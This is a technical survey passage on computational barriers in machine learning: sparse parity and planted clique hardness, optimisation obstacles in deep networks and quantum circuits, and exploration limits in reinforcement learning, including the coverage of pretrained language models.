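If the hidden subset has only k bits, there are far fewer possibilities. With 100 bits there are 161,700 subsets of size 3, so a learner can try them all, even with noise, but there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets of size 10. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the best general method, by Gregory Valiant, takes n^(ck) steps for some c < 1, and nobody knows a method whose exponent grows more slowly than k. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-Noise (extended Abstract)* gives simpler methods for low noise that need only polynomial memory.

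Ordinary neural networks can learn sparse parities too. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of network on them, including transformers. The networks succeeded after about n^(O(k)) training steps, close to the limit for statistical queries. Their error was no better than guessing for most of the training, then dropped suddenly.

During the long plateau, the networks were making progress that did not appear in the error, so training only looked like random search. In +1/−1 notation, a parity is the product of its bits, and the gradient for the weight on bit i depends on the parity multiplied by bit i. The result is a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is in the subset, because the two copies of bit i cancel, and k + 1 bits if it is not. A typical unit in an untrained network correlates more strongly with shorter products, so the weights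 on bits in the subset get slightly larger gradients. The difference is tiny for large k, but it accumulates until the network has found the subset.

The relevant bits can also be found when 0 and 1 are not equally likely, because the vectors in the query argument are then no longer perpendicular. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 3/4 and the subset has five bits. Each relevant bit then has a covariance of about 0.05 with the label in +1/−1 notation, while every other bit has none. A few thousand examples are enough to see the difference. This covariance shrinks exponentially with the subset size k, so the method is practical only for subsets of up to about log n bits. *Adam Klivans's Theory Papers* lists a 2025 method that Klivans developed with Chandrasekaran for learning functions of this many variables when the input bits also influence one another.

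### Functions learnable in stages

A large parity becomes easier to learn if the label also contains information about smaller ones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2021), in *The Staircase Property*, studied functions such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

where each x is +1 or −1 and the learner does not know which input bits play these roles. Only one single bit correlates with the label, so the learner can find x₁ by testing each bit. It then tests the product of x₁ with every other bit to find x₂, and continues in the same way. With 100 bits and ten terms, this takes at most 955 tests. If the label were only the last term, a parity of ten bits, there would be 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates.

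In 2023, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz followed this up with a measure called the leap, the largest number of new bits that a learner has to discover at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ has leap 1, and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 3. They conjectured that the time gradient descent takes grows roughly as n to the power of the leap, or as n² if the leap is 1, and proved versions of this for restricted networks and training methods. On this account, the number of variables matters less than whether intermediate signals let the learner find them a few at a time. The failure of deep networks on the altered Random Hierarchy Model is consistent with this, since Cagnetta and colleagues had removed the correlations between small parts of the string and the class.

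### Showing the intermediate steps

A teacher can supply the signals that the label lacks. Suppose the hidden subset has eight bits out of 100. Along with the final parity, the teacher gives the parities of four pairs of relevant bits, then of two groups of four. Each of these seven values is the parity of two input bits or two earlier values, so a learner can find the right two by testing at most a few thousand pairs. All seven take fewer than 40,000 tests, compared with about 1.9 × 10¹¹ possible subsets of size eight.

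Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can learn parity efficiently using chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. Without those steps in the training data, any gradient method with limited precision needs a very large number of updates. If training includes the intermediate parities and supplies the correct earlier values at every step, one gradient update is enough. If the model has to rely on its own earlier values, it can still learn efficiently when extra data let it check whether they are consistent.

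In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) later studied how much of this help a learner needs, using a task that applies k hidden rearrangements in sequence. They proved that statistical query methods limited to polynomially many queries need a number of examples exponential in k if they see only the full task. If training also includes shorter versions of the task, either in order of difficulty or all mixed together, the number of examples needed becomes polynomial in k.

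Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning after Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied parity data in which a few examples include worked solutions and most give only the answer. A model trained to imitate this mixture usually guesses the answer without working through the steps. It is right more often when it writes out the steps, so training that rewards correct answers makes it write out the steps more often, until it can solve the task reliably.

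In these cases the extra data supply most of the information that is hard to learn. A teacher who provides intermediate parities must already know the hidden subset. Such data may be easy to obtain for tasks that people or existing programs can already solve step by step, but there are no worked examples for a parity that nobody has solved.

### The planted clique problem

LPN has a gap between what the data determine and what known algorithms can find efficiently. The planted clique problem has the same kind of gap, but without labels. A clique is a group of vertices that are all linked to each other. Computational Complexity's example of 300 mutual friends concerns a clique in an existing network, whereas the planted clique problem uses a random one. Each pair of n vertices is linked with probability ½, and then someone chooses k vertices at random and links all of them to each other. The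 task is to find these k vertices.

Without the planted clique, the largest clique in such a network has about 2 log₂ n members, or about 40 for a million vertices. Anyone who could examine every group of vertices would therefore notice a planted clique of 100. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for planted cliques that grow more slowly than √n, which is 1,000 for a million vertices (Kunisky and Mao, 2026, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*).

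Counting links shows where √n comes from. In a network of a million vertices, each vertex has about 500,000 links, with a typical random variation of 500. Belonging to a clique of 10,000 adds about 5,000 links, which is easy to see. Belonging to a clique of 100 adds only about 50, well within that variation. More sophisticated methods combine weak signals from many vertices. In 2015 Deshpande and Montanari reached cliques of about 0.61√n in roughly n² steps, close to the time needed to read the network. Kunisky and Mao reach 0.332√n in about the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices, which is roughly n^2.25 steps with the exponent OpenAI established in 2026.

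Guessing can lower the threshold further. If a program correctly guesses two members of the clique and keeps only the vertices linked to both, about a quarter of the network remains, along with the whole clique. The clique is then twice as large relative to the square root of the network's size. But finding such a pair takes about n random guesses, so halving the size of the smallest detectable clique multiplies the running time by about n. This method can therefore find a clique whose size is any fixed fraction of √n in polynomial time, but not one of size n^0.4. Exhaustive search for small cliques takes about n^(c log n) steps for some constant c, so even these harder cases take less than exponential time.

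The planted clique conjecture holds that no polynomial-time algorithm can find planted cliques much smaller than √n. It would not follow from P ≠ NP, because it concerns random inputs. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) proved in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* that most versions of the conjecture are equivalent. For example, a method that succeeded on only a small but non-negligible fraction of networks would yield one that almost never fails. Kunisky and Mao list the other main evidence, which is proofs that particular families of algorithms fail. These include statistical queries, low-degree polynomials in the network's links, and sum-of-squares methods, which solve increasingly large semidefinite programs.

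### Lattice methods and a barrier that failed

Such evidence can be misleading. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna, 2022) studied points in d dimensions that look like random noise except along one hidden direction, where every point has a coordinate of exactly +1 or −1. The task is to recover these signs. In principle d + 1 points are enough. Low-degree polynomials fail with fewer than about d² points, and sum-of-squares methods also need many more than d + 1. Theorists had taken such results on many similar problems as a sign that no fast algorithm exists.

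The team found a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only d + 1 points:

1. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation. The program computes weights for which the weighted sum of the points is zero.
2. The sum is also zero along the hidden direction, so adding up the weights, each multiplied by its point's unknown sign, gives zero.
3. The signs are therefore a whole-number solution, consisting only of +1 and −1, to an equation with known coefficients. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, looks for small whole-number solutions of this kind. It can miss the smallest by an exponential factor, but if the program knows the weights to enough digits, every unrelated solution is larger still.

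This works only if the coordinates are almost exactly +1 and −1. Like Gaussian elimination, the algorithm relies on exact relations between individual data points, and a modest amount of noise destroys them. Many theorists therefore think lower bounds for these families of algorithms are better predictions when the data are noisy.

The predictions can still be wrong when there is noise. Kothari and colleagues proved that sum-of-squares methods fail on a version of their noisy linear equations at a level usually taken to mean that the problem requires exponential time. Yet their algorithm, which extends the grouping method of Blum and colleagues, solves it in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. This gap between the predicted and actual running times is small compared with the one for LLL, since both times are far beyond polynomial.

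### Learning neural networks

Small neural networks can compute parities. One unit can add up the relevant bits, and about k more can turn the total into "odd" or "even". A method guaranteed to learn every small network would therefore have to learn parities as well. Researchers have proved several other hardness results for learning an unknown network from examples of its inputs and outputs, and the results depend heavily on the inputs they assume:

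- Klivans and Sherstov showed in 2006 that networks with two layers of yes/no units are hard for every polynomial-time method, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. An adversary chooses the distribution of the inputs.
- For Gaussian inputs, meaning independent numbers from a bell curve, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues proved a bound in 2020 for networks with one hidden layer of k units. Methods that only correlate labels with functions of the input, including gradient descent on the squared error, need resources that grow as n^(ck) for some constant c > 0.
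- Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka proved in 2022 that networks with two hidden layers need more than polynomial resources from any statistical query method, even with Gaussian inputs and no noise. Under a cryptographic assumption they are hard for every polynomial-time method.
- Song, Zadik and Bruna showed in 2021 that a single unit that outputs a cosine is hard to learn from Gaussian inputs if the labels are slightly noisy, again assuming that lattice problems are hard. With almost no noise, LLL learns it in polynomial time.

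*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026) extends this approach to much simpler functions, including juntas, which depend on only a few variables. LWE, or learning with errors, resembles LPN but uses arithmetic modulo a larger number and small numerical errors. The paper shows how to turn a sufficiently fast method for learning juntas into a fast method for distinguishing LWE equations from random ones. Learning juntas is therefore hard if LWE takes nearly exponential time to solve. Nobody has proved that it does. However, the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December do not affect the new US encryption standards, some of which rely on a variant of LWE.

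In all these results, the theorist chooses the function to be learned and often hides a parity or a cryptographic problem in it, though the inputs may be simple. The results show that no efficient method of the stated kind learns every small network, but not that the functions behind text or photographs are among the hard ones, which matters for the claim that learning human-like AI is intractable. Efficient methods do exist for some other choices of function and distribution. Klivans lists a polynomial-time method from 2026 that learns a single yes/no unit from yes/no inputs even when some of the data are corrupted. The same list includes the first efficient algorithms for testing whether a training set satisfies the noise assumptions that a learning method relies on.

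## Optimisation barriers in training deep networks

Engineers train a network by adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on the training examples. The loss depends on every parameter, so for a large language model it is a function of hundreds of billions of variables. No method can reliably find the lowest point of an arbitrary function of that many variables. Training succeeds anyway, partly because network losses are not arbitrary functions and partly because engineers design networks to be easy to train.

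### Searching for the lowest point

Suppose a function has d variables, each between 0 and 1, and its value never changes by more than the distance moved. Benning (2025) explains in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* that finding a point whose value is within ε of the lowest takes about (1/ε)^d evaluations in the worst case. The cell-counting argument for sample complexity applies here too. The function could be flat except for a dip inside one cell that the search skipped, so no method does much better than trying every point on a regular grid.

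Knowing the gradient hardly helps, because it is zero everywhere outside the dip and so never points towards it. If the gradient also changes gradually, the exponent falls from d to d/2, but only because a smooth dip of a given depth has to be wider.

A network's loss usually does have a gradient to follow, and backpropagation computes it for all parameters at once. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most M. A step of 1/M times the gradient then lowers the loss by at least g²/(2M), where g is the gradient's length. As long as g stays above ε, each step lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2M). The loss can't fall below its minimum, so gradient descent must reach a point with g below ε within

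2M × (starting loss − lowest loss)/ε²

steps. The number of variables does not appear in this bound. But a point with almost no gradient may still have a high loss, because it may be a saddle point or a bad local minimum.

### Saddle points

At a saddle point, such as the top of a mountain pass, the gradient is zero but the function rises in some directions and falls in others. Saddle points should be far more common than local minima in high dimensions. If each of d directions were independently and equally likely to curve up or down, only one in 2^d points with zero gradient would curve up in every direction, making it a local minimum.

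Near the saddle point of x² − y², gradient descent with a step size of 1/4 halves x at each step and multiplies y by 1.5. Starting from y = 0.01, it takes 12 steps to pass y = 1. It would converge to the saddle point if y were exactly 0, but a random start has practically no chance of that.

A series of saddle points can cause much longer delays. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes close to d saddle points in a row. To leave each one, a different variable must grow, and that variable has been shrinking towards zero during all the earlier delays. At the rates in the example above, the variable halves with every step of delay and takes 1.7 steps to double again. Each further saddle point therefore multiplies the total time by about 2.7. If the first takes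 10 steps, passing ten takes about 79,000 steps and passing 20 takes about 1.7 billion.

Small random pushes remove the delay. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analysed a version of gradient descent that moves to a random nearby point whenever the gradient becomes very small. They proved that gradient descent gets stuck only from a thin band of points around a saddle point, which a random push is very unlikely to hit. If the push sets the shrunken variable to about 0.001, escape takes about 17 steps however long the earlier delays were, so 20 saddle points take about 340 steps. For a network with d parameters, the paper's bound on the number of steps grows as log⁴(d)/ε², so going from ten parameters to a billion multiplies it by 9⁴, or about 6,600.

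The guarantee requires the gradient and the curvature to change gradually, and every saddle point to have a direction that clearly curves downwards. It ensures only an approximate local minimum, which may not be the lowest point. In practice, training already includes some randomness because each step uses a small batch of examples. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) proves a similar result for noisy gradients with added perturbations, although without one smoothness condition the bound grows in proportion to d.

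### Gradients in deep networks

Backpropagation finds how an early parameter affects the loss by multiplying the derivatives of all the later layers, so gradients can shrink or grow exponentially with the number of layers. If each of 100 layers has a derivative of 0.9, the product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the earliest layers barely learn. If each derivative is 1.1, the product is about 14,000 and the updates overshoot. In real layers the derivatives are matrices, but they can shrink or stretch gradients in the same way.

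Careful initialisation gives the weights the right scale at the start of training. A unit with n inputs multiplies each input by a random weight and adds the results. If the weights have a typical size of σ, the sum is typically σ√n times as large as one input, so signals keep their size when σ = 1/√n. Simon and colleagues trace this rule to a 1998 paper by LeCun and others. With 1,000 inputs, σ should be about 0.032, and weights 10% smaller would produce the factor of 0.9 above. The exact constant in the rule depends on the function each unit applies to its sum.

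The weights change during training, so initialisation alone isn't enough to keep the signals inside the network at a standard size. Normalisation rescales them to that size at every step, so doubling all the weights just before a normalisation layer has no effect on the output.

Residual connections add the identity map to each layer, so that the layer turns its input h into h + r(h) instead of r(h). If r has derivative a, the whole layer has derivative 1 + a. For several layers, the product is

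(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)(1 + a₃)… = 1 + (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …) + (a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + …) + … + a₁a₂a₃…

A plain network has only the last term, which vanishes if each layer's derivative is small. The 1 at the start comes from the path that skips every r, and it doesn't shrink with depth. With 100 layers and a = 0.01 in each, the plain product is 10⁻²⁰⁰ and the residual product is 2.7. The same idea works when the derivatives are matrices. If the derivative of r changes any vector by at most 1% of its length, each residual layer multiplies a gradient's length by between 0.99 and 1.01, and 100 layers multiply it by between 0.37 and 2.7.

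The contributions of r must stay small, since a = 0.1 in every layer would bring back the factor of 14,000. Simon and colleagues describe two ways to keep them small in very deep networks: dividing each contribution by the depth, or by the square root of the depth. Dividing by the square root works because contributions with random signs partly cancel. The two choices lead to different trained networks, and it is not yet clear which matters more. Neither limits what the network can compute by much, because r can learn the difference between a layer's input and the desired output.

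### Local minima and very wide networks

Small networks can get stuck at bad local minima. A common type of unit multiplies its input by a weight w and outputs the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. If all the inputs are positive and w starts out negative, the unit outputs 0 for every example, and no small change to w makes a difference, so a network with only this unit cannot improve. If a network has 20 such units whose weights have random signs, the chance that all of them start out inactive is about one in a million.

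In 2018 theorists began to prove that gradient descent can reduce the training loss of a wide enough network to zero. Each training example has a gradient, which describes how the network's output on that example changes with the parameters. The neural tangent kernel, K, is a table of the inner products between these gradients. If u is the list of errors on all the examples and the steps are very small, the errors change at the rate −Ku. When the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some λ > 0, the errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt), where t is the training time. The squared length of the loss gradient is also at least λ times the sum of the squared errors, so gradient descent meets no saddle points or bad local minima, where the gradient would be zero but some errors would not.

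The basic version of the theorem uses squared error and needs several conditions:

- The network has at least as many parameters as there are outputs to fit, and the examples' gradients are linearly independent. Otherwise λ is zero.
- The weights start at random with a size of about 1/√width, and the steps are small.
- The network is so wide compared with the number of examples that K barely changes during training.

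Real networks usually fail the last condition because, as Simon and colleagues note, engineers train them at widths far smaller than the number of examples. Large language models often fail the first too, because they may have hundreds of billions of parameters but learn from trillions of tokens. Some recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, comes closer to what the theorem describes.

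Keeping K fixed also means that the network's internal features hardly change, so they can't adapt to the data. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes this as a major limit on how far the theorem applies to real training. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiply the network's output by 0.1, the hidden weights grow and line up with those of the smaller network. When they multiply it by 30, the loss still falls but the hidden weights barely move. Networks whose hidden weights barely move tend to need more examples.

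*Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025) extends earlier results to a broad class of networks. It proves that their training loss almost always falls exponentially fast if gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. These convergence results are consistent with the hardness results for learning networks and parities, because a wide network can fit every training example of a parity and still do no better than guessing on new ones.

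### What happens during real training

Researchers have recently made more progress by studying how training proceeds than by extending these guarantees. One example is work on the edge of stability. If the loss curves upwards with curvature S in some direction, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηS. Once S exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so one would expect training to diverge.

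In experiments that use all the examples at every step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η, or 200 when η = 0.01, and stays there. Simon and colleagues explain that the growing oscillations push the parameters back towards regions of lower curvature. In 2025 Cohen and others showed that a smooth downhill path with a penalty on curvature closely predicts the route training takes in realistic networks. Their result describes how training remains stable but not why it reaches a low loss. Nobody has a good explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks or why some optimisers work better than others.

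Benning studies random functions instead of worst-case ones. For a broad class of these, the progress of gradient methods becomes more predictable as the number of variables grows, and in the limit every run improves at the same rate. How much this explains about real networks depends on whether their losses resemble these random functions.

### Barren plateaus in quantum circuits

Quantum machine learning has a vanishing-gradient problem that is much harder to solve. A general state of n qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, takes 2ⁿ numbers to describe. In a typical design, a circuit of operations with adjustable angles transforms the state, and measurements give the loss. An ordinary computer then adjusts the angles by gradient descent.

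McClean, Boixo and colleagues (2018) proved in *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* that if such a circuit is random enough, its gradients are zero on average and their typical size shrinks exponentially with n. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, and for a similar reason nearly all quantum states give almost the same average measurement. The loss is therefore almost flat, which physicists call a barren plateau. In simulations of up to 24 qubits, about 10n layers were enough to produce one, even though the loss depended on only two qubits.

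A classical computer can calculate a tiny gradient accurately by keeping more digits, but a quantum computer has to estimate it from repeated measurements, and the average of N runs has a random error of about 1/√N. For a loss like the one McClean and colleagues simulated, their formula gives gradients of a few times 10⁻⁸ at 50 qubits, so detecting one takes on the order of 10¹⁵ runs. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) adds that switching optimisers does not help, because the loss itself is flat.

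*Cost function dependent barren plateaus in shallow parametrized quantum circuits* proves that gradients shrink only polynomially if the circuit has few layers and each part of the loss involves only a few qubits. But a classical computer may be able to simulate such a circuit. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 qubits and ten layers of operations between neighbours, starts in a simple state, and ends with a measurement of one qubit. Only about 20 neighbouring qubits can affect the result, so a classical program can ignore the rest and keep track of about a million (2²⁰) numbers.

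*Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) argues that circuits designed to avoid barren plateaus can very often be simulated classically. The loss can be written as an inner product between two vectors in an exponentially large space. Two such vectors are usually almost perpendicular, which produces the plateau. The standard remedies, such as building in symmetries or starting with small angles, keep the relevant part of the calculation in a subspace of polynomial size. A classical computer can then do the calculation there, though it sometimes needs data from an initial set of quantum measurements. Cerezo and colleagues found such a subspace in all 11 families of circuits they examined.

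Circuits on a plateau offer no quantum advantage either. *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (2025) points out that a classical program that always outputs 0 can match such a circuit almost perfectly.

A workaround can therefore remove the benefit along with the barrier. Most known ways to avoid barren plateaus give up the exponentially large space that was the reason to use a quantum computer, whereas residual connections make deep networks trainable and leave them nearly as expressive as before.

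Cerezo and colleagues' evidence comes from individual cases, and they give several reasons why it may not be conclusive. They constructed a circuit that has no plateau and is hard to simulate classically if a cryptographic assumption holds, although it doesn't resemble the circuits people normally train. A well-chosen starting point may have large gradients even if most of the landscape is flat. Some of the classical simulations take polynomial time but are still too slow to be practical, so a quantum computer could still be faster, though not exponentially. It may also be possible to train a circuit classically and then use a quantum computer to draw samples from it, which can be much harder to do classically than calculating the loss.

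Xie, Szpankowski and Grama (2026), in *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable*, add that a small subspace allows classical simulation only if someone can construct it and calculate efficiently within it. In one of their circuits, the gradients shrink only polynomially even though the state is spread mostly over exponentially large subspaces. They also provide a test that uses sample runs to estimate whether a circuit has a plateau, which researchers can apply before training it. However, every plateau-free example in their paper can be simulated classically, and they claim no quantum advantage.

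## Exploration and errors over long sequences of steps

An image classifier gets an error signal from every training example. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, the program may get no signal until it has completed a long sequence of steps correctly. Even after training, a small chance of error at each step can make failure almost certain over a long task. In the simplest versions of both problems, the chance of completing the task falls exponentially with the number of steps, called the horizon.

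### The combination lock

Theorists illustrate the lack of signal with a combination lock, a step-by-step version of the lock with n switches. At each of H steps, the learner chooses one of A actions, and it gets a reward only if every choice is correct, so guessing at random takes about A^H attempts. With two actions and 50 steps, that is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ attempts, which would take about 36,000 years at a thousand attempts a second.

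Most real tasks are less arbitrary than this, so theorists asked how much structure a learner needs. The value of an action is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Suppose every action in every state has d known features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. Three papers have shown that, even though only the d weights are unknown, a number of attempts polynomial in d and H is not always enough to find them.

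### Why a good description of the values is not enough

Fitting the weights would be easy if the learner could measure the values. But to measure the value of an early action, it would have to act optimally for the rest of the task, which is what it is trying to learn.

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) turned the lock into a tree with H levels. Each state has two actions that lead to two new states, and only one of the 2^(H−1) states at the last level has a reward. Each state's features are a random direction in d-dimensional space, and random directions are nearly perpendicular when d is large. If the weights at each level equal the features of the state on the path to the reward, the weighted sum is 1 for that state and close to 0 for all the others, which almost exactly matches the states' true values.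 About 14,000 features are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 for 50 steps.

However, only someone who already knew the winning path could write down these weights. The learner still needs on the order of 2^H attempts, even if it knows in advance where every action leads.

The small error in the description matters because, as Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013, a learner acts suboptimally in at most d attempts if the values are exactly linear and nothing is random. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proved that noise in the final reward can force any method to use a number of queries exponential in d or in H, whichever is smaller, even when the values are exactly linear. In the paper's construction, the best action has a clear advantage at the start, but the learner would have to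 find it among exponentially many actions. Near the end, its advantage is exponentially small, so the noise hides it.

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) gives an example without the tiny advantages, in which the best action always beats the second best by at least 1/24. However, each step ends the attempt with a probability of at least one half. The learner gets information about the weights only if it happens to choose the best of exponentially many actions or survives to the last step. The chance of surviving 50 steps is below one in 10¹⁴.

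| Work | What is linear | What else helps the learner | What makes the problem hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Values, with a small error | Two actions, no randomness, a complete map | A single reward among 2^(H−1) final states |
| Weisz and colleagues | Optimal values, exactly | A simulator that can start from any state | Exponentially many actions, noisy final reward |
| Wang and colleagues | Optimal values, exactly | A clear gap between the best action and the rest | Exponentially many actions, no restarts |

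Later in 2021, Weisz and others showed that the barrier remains even when the number of actions grows only as a small power of d or H. All these theorems concern the worst environments that satisfy the assumptions. They prove that a good description of the values does not guarantee efficient learning, but they do not prove that ordinary tasks resemble locks.

### What makes long tasks learnable

Restarting from a chosen state can remove the barrier. In the example by Wang and colleagues, a learner with a simulator can go straight to the last step. The expected reward for each action there is the weighted sum of its features, so the learner can work out the weights in polynomially many attempts, much as one solves simultaneous equations. Restarts are easy for a program that writes text, because it can return to any point in a partial answer, but a robot that has broken a cup can't return to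 the state before it broke. Restarts don't help with the tree-shaped lock, because the learner still has 2^(H−1) final states to check.

Learning is also easier when many states behave alike. In a low-rank environment, the probability of moving from one state to another is a sum of d products, each multiplying a feature of the current state and action by a number that depends only on the next state. Roughly, every action leads to some mixture of the same d situations, so experience in one state helps predict what will happen in others. Weisz and colleagues cite methods that need only polynomially many attempts in such environments if the rewards are also linear in these features. The tree is not low-rank, because every action leads to a different state.

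One demonstration is enough to solve the basic lock. In larger problems the learner has to generalise from several demonstrations, but Du and colleagues note that simple imitation needs only polynomially many if the expert's choices are a linear function of the features. If the imitator chooses wrongly in 0.2% of the situations that the expert meets, the chance that it leaves the expert's path within 50 steps is at most 10%.

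Demonstrations also make restarts more useful. A learner can start one step before the end of a successful attempt, then two steps before, and so on, so it has to discover only one new choice at a time. A lock with two actions and 50 steps then takes about 100 tries.

### How game programs avoid full search

The rules of a game let a program simulate play perfectly, so computing time limits it more than the number of trials does. With b legal moves per turn, a game can continue in b^d ways over d turns. Alpha–beta pruning skips continuations that cannot affect the program's choice of move. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees at least a draw and is now checking another. As soon as it finds one reply that lets the opponent win, it can reject the second move without checking the other replies.

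If the program always looks at the best move first, it examines only about b^(d/2) positions and still gets the same answer as a full search. With 35 moves per turn and eight turns, the number of positions falls from 2 × 10¹² to about 3 million. The growth is still exponential, but the program can look twice as far ahead for the same amount of work.

In Go, with about 250 moves per turn and 150 turns, pruning reduces 10³⁶⁰ positions to 10¹⁸⁰, which is still far too many to search. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional in 2016, used neural networks to avoid most of the search. One network estimated how promising each move was, so the program examined only a few moves per turn. Another estimated the chance of winning from a position, so the program didn't have to play each line to the end. If a program considers three moves per turn and looks ten turns ahead, it has only about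 59,000 lines to examine.

Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned these estimates by playing against itself. Search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which improved the next search. This works partly because Go, unlike a lock, provides useful feedback even when two beginners play at random, since every game has a winner.

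Alpha–beta pruning gives the same result as searching the full tree, but search with learned estimates has no such guarantee. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by steering it into positions that it evaluated incorrectly.

### Coverage in language models

Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so a model that started by producing random text would effectively never earn a reward. A pretrained model is already much more likely to produce sensible text. Its coverage is the probability it gives to good answers.

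If a model solves a problem with probability p, it takes about 1/p attempts on average to get the first reward. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and each token keeps it on track with the same probability. At 99.9% per token, 37% of attempts succeed. At 99%, one in 23,000 does, so finding a success takes a lot of compute but is possible. At 90%, one in 6 × 10⁴⁵ does, and training has no successes to reinforce. The number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the length of the solution, but pretraining can bring the per-token probability close enough to 1 that this growth doesn't matter at the lengths required.

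Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this dependence for algorithms that use a pretrained model by sampling from it. They proved that poor coverage sets a lower limit on computing time. The number of rewards the learner must observe is not subject to the same limit, because a learner with unlimited computing power could work out which answers would be most informative to try.

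Coverage also explains the result of the parity experiment by Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues. Their model could learn to write out the steps because a few worked examples had already given step-by-step answers a noticeable probability.

### Feedback on every step or only on the answer

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which steps were right. One remedy is to have people check each step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an early comparison by Lightman and colleagues, who trained a second model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Training this model on human judgments of each step improved performance by about 8% compared with training it only on whether final answers were correct.

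Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard coverage assumptions, learning from feedback on outcomes needs at most polynomially more data, as a function of the horizon, than learning from feedback on each step. Results like those above, and the number of possible sequences, had led many researchers to think that feedback on outcomes was fundamentally weaker, but the proof shows that this is largely wrong for the amount of data needed.

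A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose a task has 50 steps with two choices each, and the learner sees only how many choices were right. It chooses at random and, for each step, compares the average scores for the two choices. The right choice adds one point, while the other 49 choices make the score vary by about 3.5 points. After about a thousand attempts, the right choice has the higher average at nearly every step. This method fails on the lock because a single wrong choice hides the effect of all the others. The lock also violates the coverage assumption, unless the data already include the winning path.

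Jia and colleagues also showed how a program can produce feedback on each step without human checkers. The program completes a solution many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. If 30% of the completions from before the step succeed and 60% of those from after it do, the step scores 0.3. If no completion succeeds, every step scores zero. This feedback therefore makes learning more efficient once a model sometimes succeeds, but it can't produce the first success.

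### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If training can reinforce only what a model already does, the pretrained model might limit what it can learn. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) gave evidence for such a limit. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning by the share of problems each could solve at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k was large. The original models already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions, and six popular training algorithms performed similarly. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, added new ways of reasoning.

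Raising the probability of rare solutions can still be very valuable. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, but someone then has to recognise the right answer. If training raises its success rate to 50%, a single attempt is often enough. The same training might lower the success rate on another problem from one in 1,000 to zero, which would explain why the original models solve more problems when many attempts are allowed.

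*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can go beyond the original model if the problems follow a curriculum. For example, suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts, but the problem has two easier versions, and mastering each version makes the next one solvable about once in 1,000 attempts. A model that trains on all three in order needs thousands of attempts to find its first successes, rather than a billion. Staircase functions work the same way, because each term makes the next one easy to find.

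In 2025, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues proposed a related method that gives the model the beginning of a worked solution and shortens this hint as the model improves. This is much like starting a lock further and further from the end.

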